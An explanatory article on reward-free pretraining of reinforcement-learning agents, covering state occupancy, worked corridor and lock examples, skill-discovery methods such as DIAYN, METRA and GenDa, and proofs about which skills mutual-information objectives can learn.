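# Pretraining reinforcement-learning agents for diverse behaviour, and whether it speeds up later task learning

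## Training an agent before it has a task

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward from an environment. Researchers usually choose a task, write a reward for it, and train a neural network on that reward from randomly initialised weights, which is called training from scratch. This produces an agent for one task, so a new task requires starting again. In reward-free pretraining, the agent first spends a long time in the environment without a task, practising under a signal that it computes for itself. Researchers hope it will then need much less rewarded experience to learn a task than an agent trained from scratch. According to *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025), pretraining is especially beneficial in environments where rewards are sparse or delayed.

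Pretraining an agent before it has a task follows the example of computer vision and language processing, where networks trained on large unlabelled datasets adapt to new tasks from few examples. Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021), in *URLB*, a benchmark for agent pretraining methods, point out that pretraining in those fields only has to produce a good representation of the input, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent also has to learn how to behave.

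### States, actions and return

At each time step the environment is in some state *s*, for example the position and speed of every joint of a simulated robot. The agent chooses an action *a*, and the environment moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on *s* and *a*. The rule by which the agent chooses is its policy, written π(*a*|*s*), the probability of each action in each state. With every step comes a number, the reward. The return is the sum of these rewards with later ones counting for less:

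r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The survey *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) starts from the standard formulation, in which an agent tries to find the policy with the highest expected return. Later rewards count for less in the return, according to a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value.

Many reinforcement-learning methods train two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy. The critic, Q(*s*, *a*), estimates the return that will follow if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. Training moves Q(*s*, *a*) closer to the reward just received plus the discount factor γ times the critic's estimate for the next state and the action the actor would take there. It then adjusts the actor's weights to favour actions with high Q-values. Both networks learn from random batches of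 past transitions (state, action, reward, next state) stored in a replay buffer, so one step of experience can be used in many updates.

A critic's estimates hold for only one reward, but the states and actions in a stored transition describe the environment and remain correct under any reward.

### Where a policy spends its time

The state occupancy of a policy is the distribution of the states it visits, with later visits discounted in the same way as later rewards. For a finite set of states, the definition that Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, use comes to

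d(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s).

The factor (1 − γ) makes the values of d(*s*) add up to 1 over all states. If the agent follows its policy and stops with probability 1 − γ before each step, d(*s*) is the probability that it stops in state *s*. At γ = 0.99, it stops after 99 steps on average.

Expected return is an average of reward with the occupancy as weights. Suppose that reward depends only on the state. At time *t* the agent expects to receive Σₛ P(sₜ = s) r(s), so its expected return is the sum over *t* of γᵗ times that quantity. Changing the order of the two sums gives

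expected return = (1 / (1 − γ)) Σₛ d(s) r(s).

If the reward is 1 at the goal state and 0 everywhere else, and the policy has an occupancy of 0.02 at the goal, then at γ = 0.99 its expected return is 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2. The same identity holds for rewards that also depend on the action, with state–action pairs in place of states.

The task enters this formula only through r. The occupancy depends on the policy and the environment, so an agent can work on it before any task exists. Suppose the later task will reward a single state that is not yet known. The return will be proportional to the occupancy of that state, and a policy that never visits it will receive no reward to learn from. With *N* states, the least visited one can have an occupancy of at most 1/*N*, and only a perfectly even spread achieves that (where the environment permits one). This is the simplest argument for coverage.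 An evenly spread policy is useful as a starting point, but it is a poor solution to almost any particular task, since the best policy for a single goal stays as close to that goal as it can.

### The two phases

Laskin and colleagues turned the idea into a fixed procedure. An agent begins with random weights and an empty replay buffer. For up to 2 million steps, it acts, stores its experience in the buffer, and trains its actor and critic networks on an intrinsic reward, a quantity such as novelty that it can calculate without knowing any task. The experimenters save copies of the networks after 100,000, 500,000, 1 million and 2 million steps to test whether longer pretraining helps more. To learn a task, the agent loads the saved weights, starts again with an empty buffer, and trains for 100,000 steps on the task reward, a stage known as fine-tuning. It repeats this stage for each new task,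 starting from the same saved weights.

The lengths of the two phases vary between studies, but the phase without reward is by definition much longer. *The Laplacian Keyboard* (Chandrasekar and Machado, 2026) describes the setting as *M* steps without reward followed by *N* steps with it, where *N* is much smaller than *M*. The environment's dynamics normally stay the same in both phases, and only the reward is new.

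### A corridor and a lock

How much an agent could gain from knowing its way around differs greatly between two small environments. In both, the goal is 20 steps from the start, and the agent receives no reward until it gets there.

The first is a corridor. The agent steps forward or back with equal probability, except at the starting wall, where it can only go forward. It needs 20² = 400 steps on average to reach the far end. Lovász (1993), in *Random Walks on Graphs*, derives this from a general fact about how often a random walk returns to the same place. In a corridor *k* steps long, a walk that starts at the end comes back to it after 2*k* steps on average. One of those steps is the move away from the end, so getting from place *k* − 1 to place *k* takes 2*k* − 1 steps. Adding these up for each place in turn gives 1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2*n* − 1) = *n*². (If the wall lets the agent waste a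 step by walking into it, the figure becomes *n*(*n* + 1), or 420.)

The second environment is a combination lock. Each place offers two actions: one advances the agent and the other returns it to the start. Let E(*k*) be the average number of steps an agent acting at random takes to get *k* places along. From place *k* the agent takes one more step, and half the time that step sends it back to the start. So E(*k* + 1) = E(*k*) + 1 + ½E(*k* + 1), which simplifies to E(*k* + 1) = 2E(*k*) + 2. Since E(0) = 0, the next values are 2, 6, 14 and 30, and in general E(*n*) = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2. For 20 places this is 2,097,150 steps. The formula agrees with a textbook result on coin tossing. In *Really Great Expectations*, Lehman, Leighton and Meyer give 2ⁿ as the average number of attempts before a run of *n* tails, and an attempt at the lock lasts just under two steps on average.

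Ordinary learning does not necessarily shorten the wait for the first reward. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) describes a variant of the lock in which a learner whose value estimates all start at zero keeps them at zero until it happens to complete the rewarded sequence, so until then the estimates give it no basis for choosing one action over another. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a version in which one wrong action rules out reward for the rest of the episode, and exploration from scratch needs at least 2ⁿ samples on average to reach any reward.

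A policy already trained to travel reaches the end in 20 steps in either place. Compared with random exploration, that is faster by a factor of 20 in the corridor and about 100,000 in the lock. The second factor overstates the benefit of pretraining, because an agent trained from scratch can do better than explore at random. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that such problems become tractable if the agent receives a small penalty for every action or its value estimates start at different values. With a penalty, actions the agent has tried soon look worse than those it hasn't, so it works through the untried ones. In the lock, an agent that remembers which action failed in each place, and never repeats it, needs only *n* + *n*(*n* + 1)/4 steps on average.

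| Distance to goal | Corridor, random action | Lock, random action | Lock, never repeating a failed action | Already knowing the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 62 | 12.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 100 | 2,046 | 37.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 400 | 2,097,150 | 125 | 20 |

Memory of this sort requires the agent to recognise a place it has visited before. Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, trained two small networks on a 10-step lock with a penalty of 1 per step. The network that received its current position as input mastered the lock within 30,000 steps. The other, which received only the list of its past actions, had not reached the goal after 800,000. An agent that sees camera images, and hardly ever the same one twice, falls somewhere between these two. The case for pretraining is stronger for such an agent than for one in a lock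 with 20 numbered places.

The 20 steps also don't include the earlier search in which the agent found the combination. During that search, an intrinsic reward can give the agent something for each new place it reaches, whereas the task would reward it only at the end. Both environments are also lines, so any goal lies on the way to the far end. Where paths branch, one journey cannot pass through everything, and a covering policy finds a given goal only with some probability on each attempt.

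### What the agent carries over

Pretraining leaves several things behind, and studies differ in which of them they pass on to the task phase.

The most common choice is to reuse the *weights*. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained actor and critic, and can change all of their weights from the first update.

*Learned features* are the output of an encoder, the part of the network that turns an observation such as an image into a shorter list of numbers. According to Xie and colleagues, a common practice is to freeze the encoder and train a new network on top of it. Chandrasekar and Machado describe a more ambitious use. If the task reward is approximately a weighted sum of the features, the agent can find the weights by linear regression on a small number of rewarded samples, then look up a policy it prepared for those weights in advance. If the reward is not such a sum, that policy can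 be far from the best one.

*Behaviour* means the pretrained policy when it is used to choose actions. The agent may use it to explore while a different network learns the task. Or the agent may have a collection of skills, all produced by one policy that takes an extra input *z*, which is fixed at a different value for each skill. A second policy then learns when to run each skill. If the pretrained weights are copied into a new policy, that policy starts with the same behaviour, but fine-tuning can overwrite it. An agent that also keeps the old policy frozen can still use the original behaviour later.

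*Stored data* are the transitions from the reward-free phase. In *The Challenges of Exploration for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2022) discard the exploring policy, label each old transition with the new task's reward, and train a fresh agent on the result with no further interaction. One dataset can therefore serve many tasks. This only works if the reward can be calculated from recorded observations, and Pratticò and colleagues object that in many sparse-reward problems the agent learns whether it has succeeded only by reaching the goal.

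An experiment by Pratticò and colleagues shows why the effects of a pretrained encoder and a pretrained policy should be considered separately. Their method, ROVER, trains a policy to visit states evenly. They tested it in a grid of five rooms, where the later task had a dense reward, the negative distance to the goal. When the agent observed its state directly, starting from the ROVER policy gave no significant advantage, as expected when the reward guides the agent at every step and leaves little need to explore. When the agent observed images, starting from the pretrained networks made learning substantially faster. The encoder is probably the cause, although they did not test it separately from the policy. Without the first result, the speedup might be credited to exploration.

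Gathering good data is also different from learning a good starting policy. The same researchers trained new agents offline on transitions gathered by several methods. For the most distant goal, when the learning algorithm kept to actions well represented in the data, only ROVER's transitions produced an agent that reached the goal. With an ordinary algorithm, transitions from CIC, a method that learns skills, gave a better average score than ROVER's (−143 against −222, where −300 is failure). The standard errors were around 140, so this second result is weak evidence that CIC's data was better. The first result is clear enough to show that a dataset's usefulness depends on the algorithm that learns from it.

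### What "speeds up" can mean

The most common claim is that a pretrained agent needs fewer rewarded steps to reach a given score, or scores higher after a fixed number of them. Laskin and colleagues measure the score after 100,000 rewarded steps. Their baseline, trained from scratch, also gets 100,000 steps, which is the right comparison if the reward-free steps used in pretraining don't need to be counted.

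If pretraining time matters, the comparison should count total steps, including pretraining. Laskin and colleagues divide each score in the benchmark by that of an agent trained on the task itself for 2 million steps. An agent given the full 2 million steps of pretraining has used 2.1 million in total by the time it is scored. If its normalised score is below 1, it has done worse than direct training did with 2 million steps, so direct training would have been the better use of the time for a single task.

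Pretraining can speed up learning without raising the final score. A pretrained agent may be ahead for the first 100,000 steps and still end at the same level as the agent it is compared with, or at a lower one. *From Pixels to Temporal Correlations* (2026) reports that pretraining improves both sample efficiency and asymptotic performance, the level at which learning flattens out.

Finally, zero-shot performance is the task score before any learning on the task reward, although Chandrasekar and Machado follow a convention that still counts an agent as zero-shot after it has fitted a linear regression to some rewarded samples. A good initial score doesn't guarantee quick improvement afterwards, so Pappalardo's *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) reports separate gains for zero-shot use, adaptation over a few episodes and longer fine-tuning.

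If pretraining takes *P* steps and saves *S* steps on each later task, it reduces the total number of steps once the agent has learned more than *P*/*S* tasks. The benchmark of Laskin and colleagues has four tasks for each simulated body, so 2 million steps of pretraining would have to save 500,000 steps per task to break even over those four.

*S* depends on which agent the pretrained one is compared with. Suppose an agent learns the combination of the 20-step lock before it has a task, in the 125 steps that careful exploration needs, and can then reach the end in 20. This saves about 2.1 million steps per task compared with acting randomly, so the agent makes up for the 125 pretraining steps on the first task. It saves only 105 steps per task compared with an agent that explores just as carefully but starts from scratch each time, so it breaks even during the second task.

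The value of *K* needs the same care. Pratticò and colleagues report that ROVER needed 2,800 steps to cover a three-room grid of 43 states. They divide this by 43 possible goals to get an overhead of 65 steps per goal. In larger grids of up to 153 states, the overhead stayed between 63 and 74 steps per goal. They add that with infinitely many possible goals it would approach zero. But pretraining can save steps only on tasks that the agent goes on to perform, so the total should be divided by the number of those tasks. With five tasks in the three-room grid, the overhead is 560 steps per task.

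The rule also counts all steps equally, although some often take more effort than others. Xie and colleagues note that reward functions take considerable effort to design and require expert knowledge. Where a person has to judge each outcome, a rewarded step may take many times as much effort as an unrewarded one. If it takes *c* times as much, pretraining saves effort overall after *P*/(*cS*) tasks, with *S* counted in rewarded steps.

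## Learning distinguishable skills without a reward

An agent without a task still needs some measure of how well it is doing. One option is to reward it for learning many behaviours that an observer could tell apart. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea in a pretraining method usually called DIAYN. A single policy network produces all the skills, and it takes a label *z*, such as "skill 17", as an extra input. A second network, the discriminator, receives only a state and estimates which skill the agent was using when it got there. The agent's reward increases with the probability that the discriminator assigns to the correct skill.

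### The objective

Entropy measures uncertainty. If p(*z*) is the probability that the agent uses skill *z*, the entropy of the skill is

H[Z] = −Σ p(z) log p(z).

The entropy H[Z] is 0 if the agent always uses the same skill, and log *N* if it uses *N* skills equally often (all logarithms here are natural). H[Z|S] is the uncertainty about the skill that remains once the state is known. Their difference, H[Z] − H[Z|S], is the mutual information I(S;Z), which measures how much a state reveals about the skill.

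DIAYN starts from three quantities:

I(S;Z) + H[A|S] − I(A;Z|S).

The first term is large when different skills lead to different states. The second is the entropy of the actions in each state when all the skills are pooled. The third subtracts any information the actions give about the skill beyond what the state gives. Eysenbach and colleagues give the example of a robot arm holding a cup. If the cup does not move, an observer cannot tell how hard the arm is gripping it, so two skills that differ only in grip force should not count as different.

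The last term equals H[A|S] − H[A|S,Z]. Substituting this makes H[A|S] cancel, which leaves

H[Z] − H[Z|S] + H[A|S,Z].

H[Z] is highest when the agent uses all its skills equally often. −H[Z|S] reaches its maximum, 0, when every state identifies the skill. H[A|S,Z] is highest when each skill acts as randomly as possible. Random actions can work against the second term by carrying the agent into states that belong to another skill. Eysenbach and colleagues intend this tension, because a skill can act randomly and remain recognisable only if it stays well away from the states the others visit.

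### From the objective to a reward

The term −H[Z|S] is the average of log p(*z*|*s*) over the skills the agent uses and the states it visits. Calculating p(*z*|*s*) exactly would require knowing how often every skill visits every state. DIAYN substitutes the discriminator's estimate, q(*z*|*s*). On average, log q(*z*|*s*) can never exceed log p(*z*|*s*), and the two are equal only when the estimate is exact. Therefore

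I(S;Z) ≥ average of [log q(z|s) − log p(z)].

Training the discriminator to classify states more accurately brings the right-hand side closer to the true mutual information. Because the right-hand side is an average over visited states, the quantity in brackets can serve as the reward for each step:

r = log q(z|s) − log p(z).

The learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, handles the remaining term by adding the entropy of the policy's actions to the reward. Eysenbach and colleagues weighted this bonus by 0.1.

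Removing log p(*z*) would change what the agent learns, even though it is constant when all skills are equally likely. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so log q(*z*|*s*) alone would penalise every step, and a robot whose episode ends when it falls would maximise its reward by falling immediately. Subtracting log p(*z*) keeps the reward at or above 0 as long as the discriminator does no worse than chance.

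At the start of each episode, the agent draws a random skill and keeps it for the whole episode. It stores the states it visits together with the skill's label. The discriminator trains on these pairs as an ordinary classifier, and the policy trains on the reward that the discriminator produces. At first the skills differ only by chance. Once the discriminator detects a small difference, exaggerating it increases the policy's reward, which makes the skills easier to classify.

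The skill probabilities p(*z*) stay equal throughout training. An earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, learned these probabilities and so sampled the more recognisable skills more often. Those skills then received most of the training, and the rest had little chance to improve. Eysenbach and colleagues measured this by the effective number of skills, the exponential of the entropy H[Z]. With 50 skills and fixed probabilities, this number stays at 50. When they let the agent learn the probabilities, it fell about tenfold.

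### A worked example with 50 skills

If 50 skills are equally likely, −log p(*z*) is log 50, or 3.91, so the reward depends only on the probability the discriminator assigns to the correct skill.

| Probability given to the correct skill | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| 2% (chance) | 0 |
| 50% | 3.22 |
| 90% | 3.81 |
| 99% | 3.90 |
| 100% | 3.91 |

Once the discriminator can tell skills apart, an agent gains almost no extra reward by travelling further. For example, a simulated robot that leans to the left and stays there earns 3.81 per step if the discriminator is 90% sure which skill it is using. If it walked ten metres to the left instead, it could earn at most 0.1 more per step, an increase of less than 3%.

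The same problem exists in the objective. For a square grid, Eysenbach and colleagues proved that the first two terms reach their maximum, log 2, when two skills each roam over half of the cells. But the terms also reach log 2 when each skill stays in a different corner, pushing against the wall, because the occupied cell still identifies the skill. Only the action-entropy term favours roaming. With four possible moves and a weight of 0.1, it adds at most 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14, per step.

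DIAYN nevertheless learned some vigorous behaviour. On the half cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, its skills included running forwards and backwards at various speeds and doing flips. The one-legged hopper learned to hop in both directions, and the four-legged ant learned to walk along curves, though never in a straight line.

### Using the skills to learn a task

To test whether such skills speed up later learning, Eysenbach and colleagues scored each skill on the standard task for its robot, then fine-tuned the best one on the task reward. They copied both the actor and critic weights. The baseline had the same architecture but started from random weights. Averaged over 5 random seeds, the pretrained agent learned faster on half cheetah, hopper and ant. The plot leaves out the pretraining steps, on the assumption that pretraining uses no resources or is shared across many tasks.

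Part of this advantage may come from choosing the best skill, which requires the task reward. Running each of 50 skills for one episode of up to 1,000 steps takes up to 50,000 rewarded steps, or up to half the fine-tuning budget in the benchmark of Laskin and colleagues. Choosing the best of 50 also favours whichever skill happens to resemble the task. Eysenbach and colleagues compared the chosen skill only with a single random initialisation. A fairer test would fine-tune a skill picked at random, or give the baseline the best of 50 untrained networks.

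The scores for individual skills show how much the choice of skill could matter on each robot. On the hopper, some skills scored at least 1,000 before any fine-tuning, while standard algorithms trained directly on the task end up between 1,000 and 3,000. Choosing the best hopper skill therefore means starting near the lower end of what direct training achieves. On the ant, no learned skill scored more than an untrained ant that does nothing, which gets close to 1,000 because the task gives a bonus for survival. Fine-tuning from the best ant skill was still faster, which suggests that the pretrained weights contributed something beyond a chance match with the task.

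Selecting the skill for the task probably made the critic more useful too. During pretraining, the critic had learned to predict the discriminator's reward, which need not be related to any task. Eysenbach and colleagues found that this reward was close to the task reward for the best skill, and that copying the critic sped up learning further. The critic might be less suitable for a skill chosen without regard to the task.

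In a second set of experiments, the skills stayed fixed while a new policy, the controller, learned which one to run. In one task, the half cheetah had to jump hurdles 25 centimetres high, placed every 3 metres, and the controller chose a new skill every 10 steps. In the other, the ant had to visit five waypoints in order, with a reward of 1 at each and none in between, and the controller chose every 100 steps. On both tasks, the controller outperformed two standard algorithms and VIME, a method that adds an exploration bonus to the task reward. The ant did better still when the discriminator received only the position of its centre of mass, so that skills had to differ in where they took the ant. This version uses human knowledge of what the later task will need.

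All three competing methods chose a new action at every step, so the experiment combines two advantages, the learned skills and keeping each choice for longer. Testing a controller that chose among untrained skills would have shown how much keeping choices longer contributes.

### Why the skills don't cover more ground

In *Explore, Discover and Learn*, Campos, Trott and colleagues (2020) argued that methods like DIAYN favour places the agent already knows. With *N* skills and a perfect discriminator, q(*z*|*s*) is 1 in a familiar state that only one skill visits, so the reward is log *N*. The discriminator has no data for a state that no skill has visited. If it gives each skill a probability of 1/*N* there, the reward is log(1/*N*) + log *N* = 0. With 50 skills, an agent that enters a new room therefore earns 3.91 less per step until the discriminator learns to associate the room with the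 agent's skill. Campos and colleagues derived the same two values for methods that instead predict the state from the skill.

They then trained 10 skills in a maze whose rooms are connected by narrow openings. Most skills ended up in different parts of the first room, and together the skills reached hardly any states that a policy with random weights had not reached. The test used a method closely related to DIAYN that gives action entropy very little weight, so it lacks most of the pressure that is supposed to push DIAYN's skills apart. Eysenbach and colleagues had found that, in an open box, a larger entropy weight spreads the skills over more states until the discriminator can no longer distinguish them.

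The maze results also showed that the calculation underestimates the reward for new states. The trained discriminator had divided the first room among the skills, and it extended that division to places the agent had never been, so a new state could give about as much reward as a familiar one. The agent still had no reason to go to those places, since it could earn the same reward without leaving the room.

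Campos and colleagues' remedy, EDL, separates exploration from skill learning. It first collects states spread evenly over the environment. A network then compresses each state into one of *N* codes and learns to reconstruct the state from its code, so each code represents a region. Finally, the policy learns to reach the region for each code, with log q(*s*|*z*) as its reward. This reward function stays fixed while the policy trains, and the agent cannot increase its reward by staying in familiar places.

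In a simple maze of 5 by 5 units, EDL found skills that reached every part, using states collected by an exploration policy. In two corridors that differed only in the starting point, it found much the same skills, whereas those of the older methods changed completely. The exploration policy failed in the maze with narrow openings, so Campos and colleagues had to supply evenly spread states from an oracle, a program that knows the whole maze. They also needed an extra technique to stop the skill policy getting stuck on the way to its regions. EDL can therefore learn skills from states that cover the maze well, but it relies on another method to provide those states. Campos and colleagues assessed where the skills went, but did not test whether they made a later task quicker to learn.

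### Rewarding distance

Campos and colleagues kept mutual information as the objective and blamed the way earlier methods estimate it. In *METRA*, Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) blame mutual information itself, because it ignores distance. Two skills that end a centimetre apart score as well as two that end a kilometre apart, if an observer can distinguish the skills in each pair. The example of two skills standing in corners supports this view, because they reach the maximum mutual information even with a perfect discriminator. EDL avoids the problem only because it fixes in advance which states the skills must cover.

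METRA trains an encoder φ and treats a skill *z* as a direction in the space of the encoder's outputs. The reward for moving from *s* to *s′* is

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z,

the distance moved in the direction *z*. Over an episode the intermediate terms cancel, and the total is (φ(final state) − φ(first state)) · *z*. An agent that stands still earns nothing, however recognisable its pose.

Training could inflate this reward by stretching the encoder's space, so METRA requires φ to change by at most 1 between states one step apart. Two states *k* steps apart can then be at most *k* apart in that space. The relevant distance is therefore temporal, meaning the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to the other. With *z* of length 1, a skill can earn up to 1 per step for as long as it keeps getting further away. The encoder has only a few dimensions, so training favours the movements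 that take the agent furthest. For the ant, these are its two directions of travel across the floor, since a change of leg position takes only a few steps.

Other methods use the same kind of objective with different distances. According to *COLLIE* (2026), LSD uses straight-line distance and CSD uses a measure based on how unlikely a transition is. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) reports that both work only when the agent receives its state directly, not as images. A pixel-by-pixel comparison of two images is a poor guide to the distance between the places they show, but the number of steps between those places does not depend on how the agent observes them.

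Park, Rybkin and Levine compared METRA with 11 earlier methods on five simulated robots and manipulation tasks. Only METRA learned varied locomotion for a quadruped and a humanoid from camera images, although the floor was coloured so that the images revealed the robot's position. Methods that only explore, which led the benchmark of Laskin and colleagues at the time, covered less ground with the ant and the humanoid, because a robot can find new combinations of joint angles almost endlessly without going anywhere. When a controller learned to choose among frozen skills, METRA's skills gave the best or nearly the best result on all five later tasks, over 4 seeds. This comparison shows which pretrained skills are more useful, but not how much faster they are than training from scratch, because the other agents also used pretrained skills.

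An agent trained with METRA can also pursue a goal *g* zero-shot by computing the direction from φ(*s*) to φ(*g*) and running the corresponding skill. On five goal-reaching tasks, this worked better than LEXA, which trains a separate policy for reaching goals.

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, dispute the explanation for METRA's success. They show that METRA's training objective for the encoder closely approximates a lower bound on mutual information. METRA's reward keeps the part of this bound that rewards moving in the direction *z* and drops the part that discourages exploration. In practice, METRA enforces its limit on step size only on average, so the guarantee about temporal distance does not strictly hold. After 20 million steps with the ant, the average squared step in the encoder's space was 0.99, but individual steps varied around it.

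From this analysis Zheng and colleagues built a simpler method, CSF, which trains the encoder on the mutual-information bound and uses the same reward as METRA. Over 10 seeds, CSF performed about as well as METRA on most tasks. When they put the missing part back into the reward, CSF failed to find skills for the ant. The two groups disagree mostly about theory, since both found that mutual information alone makes a poor reward and both use a reward that grows with distance.

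### Stale labels and unfamiliar starting points

Skills that reach many states during pretraining may not work in a later task. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) identifies two weaknesses in METRA and similar methods and proposes GenDa to correct them.

The first weakness is that skill labels in the replay buffer become outdated. The buffer stores each journey with the label the agent was following at the time, but the encoder keeps changing during training, so a label that once meant "go east" may later mean "go north". Learning from the old pair then produces wrong updates to the networks. GenDa relabels each stored journey with the direction from its first state to its last, as measured by the current encoder. Because the encoder now influences its own labels, training could make them easy to match by giving every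 journey the same direction. An additional training term prevents this by pushing the directions apart.

Relabelling lets GenDa learn more from each stored step, whereas the older methods became unstable when they updated their networks more often. A controller using GenDa's humanoid skills reached random goals with a success rate of 0.73 after 2 million pretraining steps and 0.83 after 10 million. The longer pretraining helped more in a difficult maze, where it raised the success rate from 0.14 to 0.41.

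The second weakness is that the policy can tie its movements to the absolute position it observes if every pretraining episode begins at the same point. Park, Oh and colleagues moved the starting point of a trained METRA agent and found that the same *z* no longer produced the same path. They then froze the skills and trained controllers to reach random goals, either from the usual starting point or from random ones. The table gives success rates, averaged over 4 seeds, for robots that observe their state directly.

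| Skills from | Humanoid, usual start | Humanoid, random start | Quadruped, usual start | Quadruped, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSF | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| METRA | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| GenDa | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.35 |

GenDa gives its policy a filtered version of the state, produced by a second encoder that learns to keep whatever is needed to reconstruct the state but is missing from φ. Since φ mainly captures where the robot is, the filtered version mainly describes the robot's own body. When Park, Oh and colleagues removed this filter, the quadruped still covered a large area in pretraining but struggled from random starting points, which supports their explanation. Random starts also make the task harder for the controller, so the skills may not explain the whole drop in performance. A simpler remedy would be to start the pretraining episodes from many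 different places.

Park, Oh and colleagues note that rewarding distance favours large movements and so hinders the small, precise ones needed to handle objects.

### Pretraining one policy by empowerment

Mutual information can also guide a single policy that has no skill input. The empowerment of a state is the greatest mutual information an agent there can create between its actions and the state that follows. If the outcome of each action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. In the middle of an open grid, an agent that can wait or move in four directions has five possible next cells, so its empowerment is log 5, or 1.61. In a corner it has three possible next cells, so its empowerment is 1.10.

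*Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* uses empowerment as the pretraining reward, so the agent learns to go where it has the most options. Empowerment measured one step ahead captures little of the environment's layout, but over 32 steps the agent can reach almost every cell from almost any other, and the differences in empowerment between cells disappear. The paper therefore sums empowerment over all horizons, giving longer ones less weight. It was partly motivated by a proof that learning skills by maximising mutual information yields a good starting point for later tasks, though not necessarily a full set of distinct behaviours.

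The experiments used a small grid in which the later task was to reach a goal cell. Pretraining clearly sped up REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that adjusts the policy directly from observed returns. The gain was smaller for an actor-critic method, and there was no clear gain for PPO, a more refined one. DQN, which learns only action values, learned faster and reached a better final score. The paper suggests that empowerment stabilises noisy learning, and so helps less when an algorithm is already stable. However, PPO and DQN received images and had a new random goal in each episode, whereas the other two received the agent's position and trained on one goal at a time, so the different gains could come from the tasks as well as the algorithms.

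The method also calculates the empowerment of every cell before pretraining begins, which requires knowing where each action leads. In a small grid, an agent with that knowledge could plan a route to any goal. Empowerment pretraining would be more useful in environments too large to map this way, but the paper leaves estimating empowerment there to future work.

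## What can be proved about these skills

*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) proves that skills that maximise mutual information generally do not include the best policy for every task, however many skills the agent learns. It also proves that the skills' average state distribution is the best possible starting point for one idealised way of learning a task.

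### Policies as points, rewards as directions

In an environment with |S| states, a policy's occupancy is a list of |S| numbers that add up to 1, so each policy corresponds to a point in |S|-dimensional space. With three states, the possible lists fill a triangle, and each corner represents spending all the time in one state. The environment's dynamics usually prevent any policy from reaching part of this triangle.

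The points that policies can reach form a polytope, a convex shape with flat sides. To see why it is convex, take two policies with occupancies d₁ and d₂. An agent that tosses a coin at the start of each episode, and follows one of them throughout, has an occupancy halfway between the two. A single policy can achieve the same result. To give weight λ to the first policy, the agent follows it in state *s* with probability

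λd₁(s) / (λd₁(s) + (1 − λ)d₂(s)).

At λ = ½, it therefore mostly imitates whichever policy visits that state more often.

Expected return is proportional to Σ d(s)r(s), so a reward function acts as a direction in this space, and the best policy is the achievable point furthest in that direction. In a polytope, at least one of the furthest points is always a corner, so every reward that depends only on the state has an optimal policy at a corner. Every corner is also optimal for some such reward. An agent with one policy for each corner could solve any task with such a reward by trying them all and keeping the best.

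### Why the skills miss some corners

The proofs measure how far apart two distributions are by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log(p(s)/q(s)).

It is 0 when the two are equal, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It is not symmetric, so D(p‖q) and D(q‖p) usually differ. If the agent uses skill *z* with probability p(*z*), and *m* is the average occupancy of its skills, then the mutual information is the skills' average divergence from *m*:

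I(S;Z) = Σ p(z) D(d_z‖m).

If a skill lies between corners, its occupancy is a weighted average of theirs. Replacing the skill with those corners, using the same weights, leaves *m* unchanged but increases the average divergence from *m*. Skills that maximise mutual information must therefore all lie at corners, so each is the best policy for some reward.

If some policy were further from *m* than one of the skills in use, the agent could increase the mutual information by shifting weight from that skill to the policy. At the maximum, therefore, all the skills in use are equally far from *m*, and no achievable policy is further away.

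This limits the number of distinct skills. The average *m* has |S| entries that must add up to 1, so |S| − 1 of them are free to vary, and the common distance is one more unknown. Each skill adds an equation, because its divergence from *m* must equal the common distance. With |S| skills there are as many equations as unknowns, and another corner could satisfy its equation only by coincidence. Eysenbach and colleagues exclude such coincidences with a regularity condition, so the agent learns at most |S| distinct skills. Without the condition, more corners could tie, but |S| skills would still be enough to reach the maximum.

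The polytope can have up to |A|^|S| corners, one for each way of assigning an action to every state, where |A| is the number of actions. With 10 states and 4 actions, there can be up to 1,048,576 corners, but there are at most 10 distinct skills.

A small example with three states and three actions shows which corners the agent ignores. The next state depends only on the chosen action and chance. Policies A, B and C, which each repeat a different action forever, are the three corners of the polytope.

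| Policy | Occupancy | Divergence from the average of A and B | Average reward if only state 3 gives reward 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.463 | 0.05 |
| B | (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | 0.463 | 0.05 |
| C | (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) | 0.021 | 0.10 |

Mutual information is highest when the agent uses A and B half the time each, which makes the average (0.475, 0.475, 0.05). The divergence of A from this average is

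0.9 log(0.9/0.475) + 0.05 log(0.05/0.475) + 0.05 log(0.05/0.05) = 0.463,

and that of B is the same by symmetry. C is much closer, so it gets no weight. Using C a tenth of the time, and A and B equally for the rest, would reduce the mutual information from 0.463 to 0.418. Yet C is the best policy when only the third state gives a reward, and an agent that has to choose between A and B gets half of C's return.

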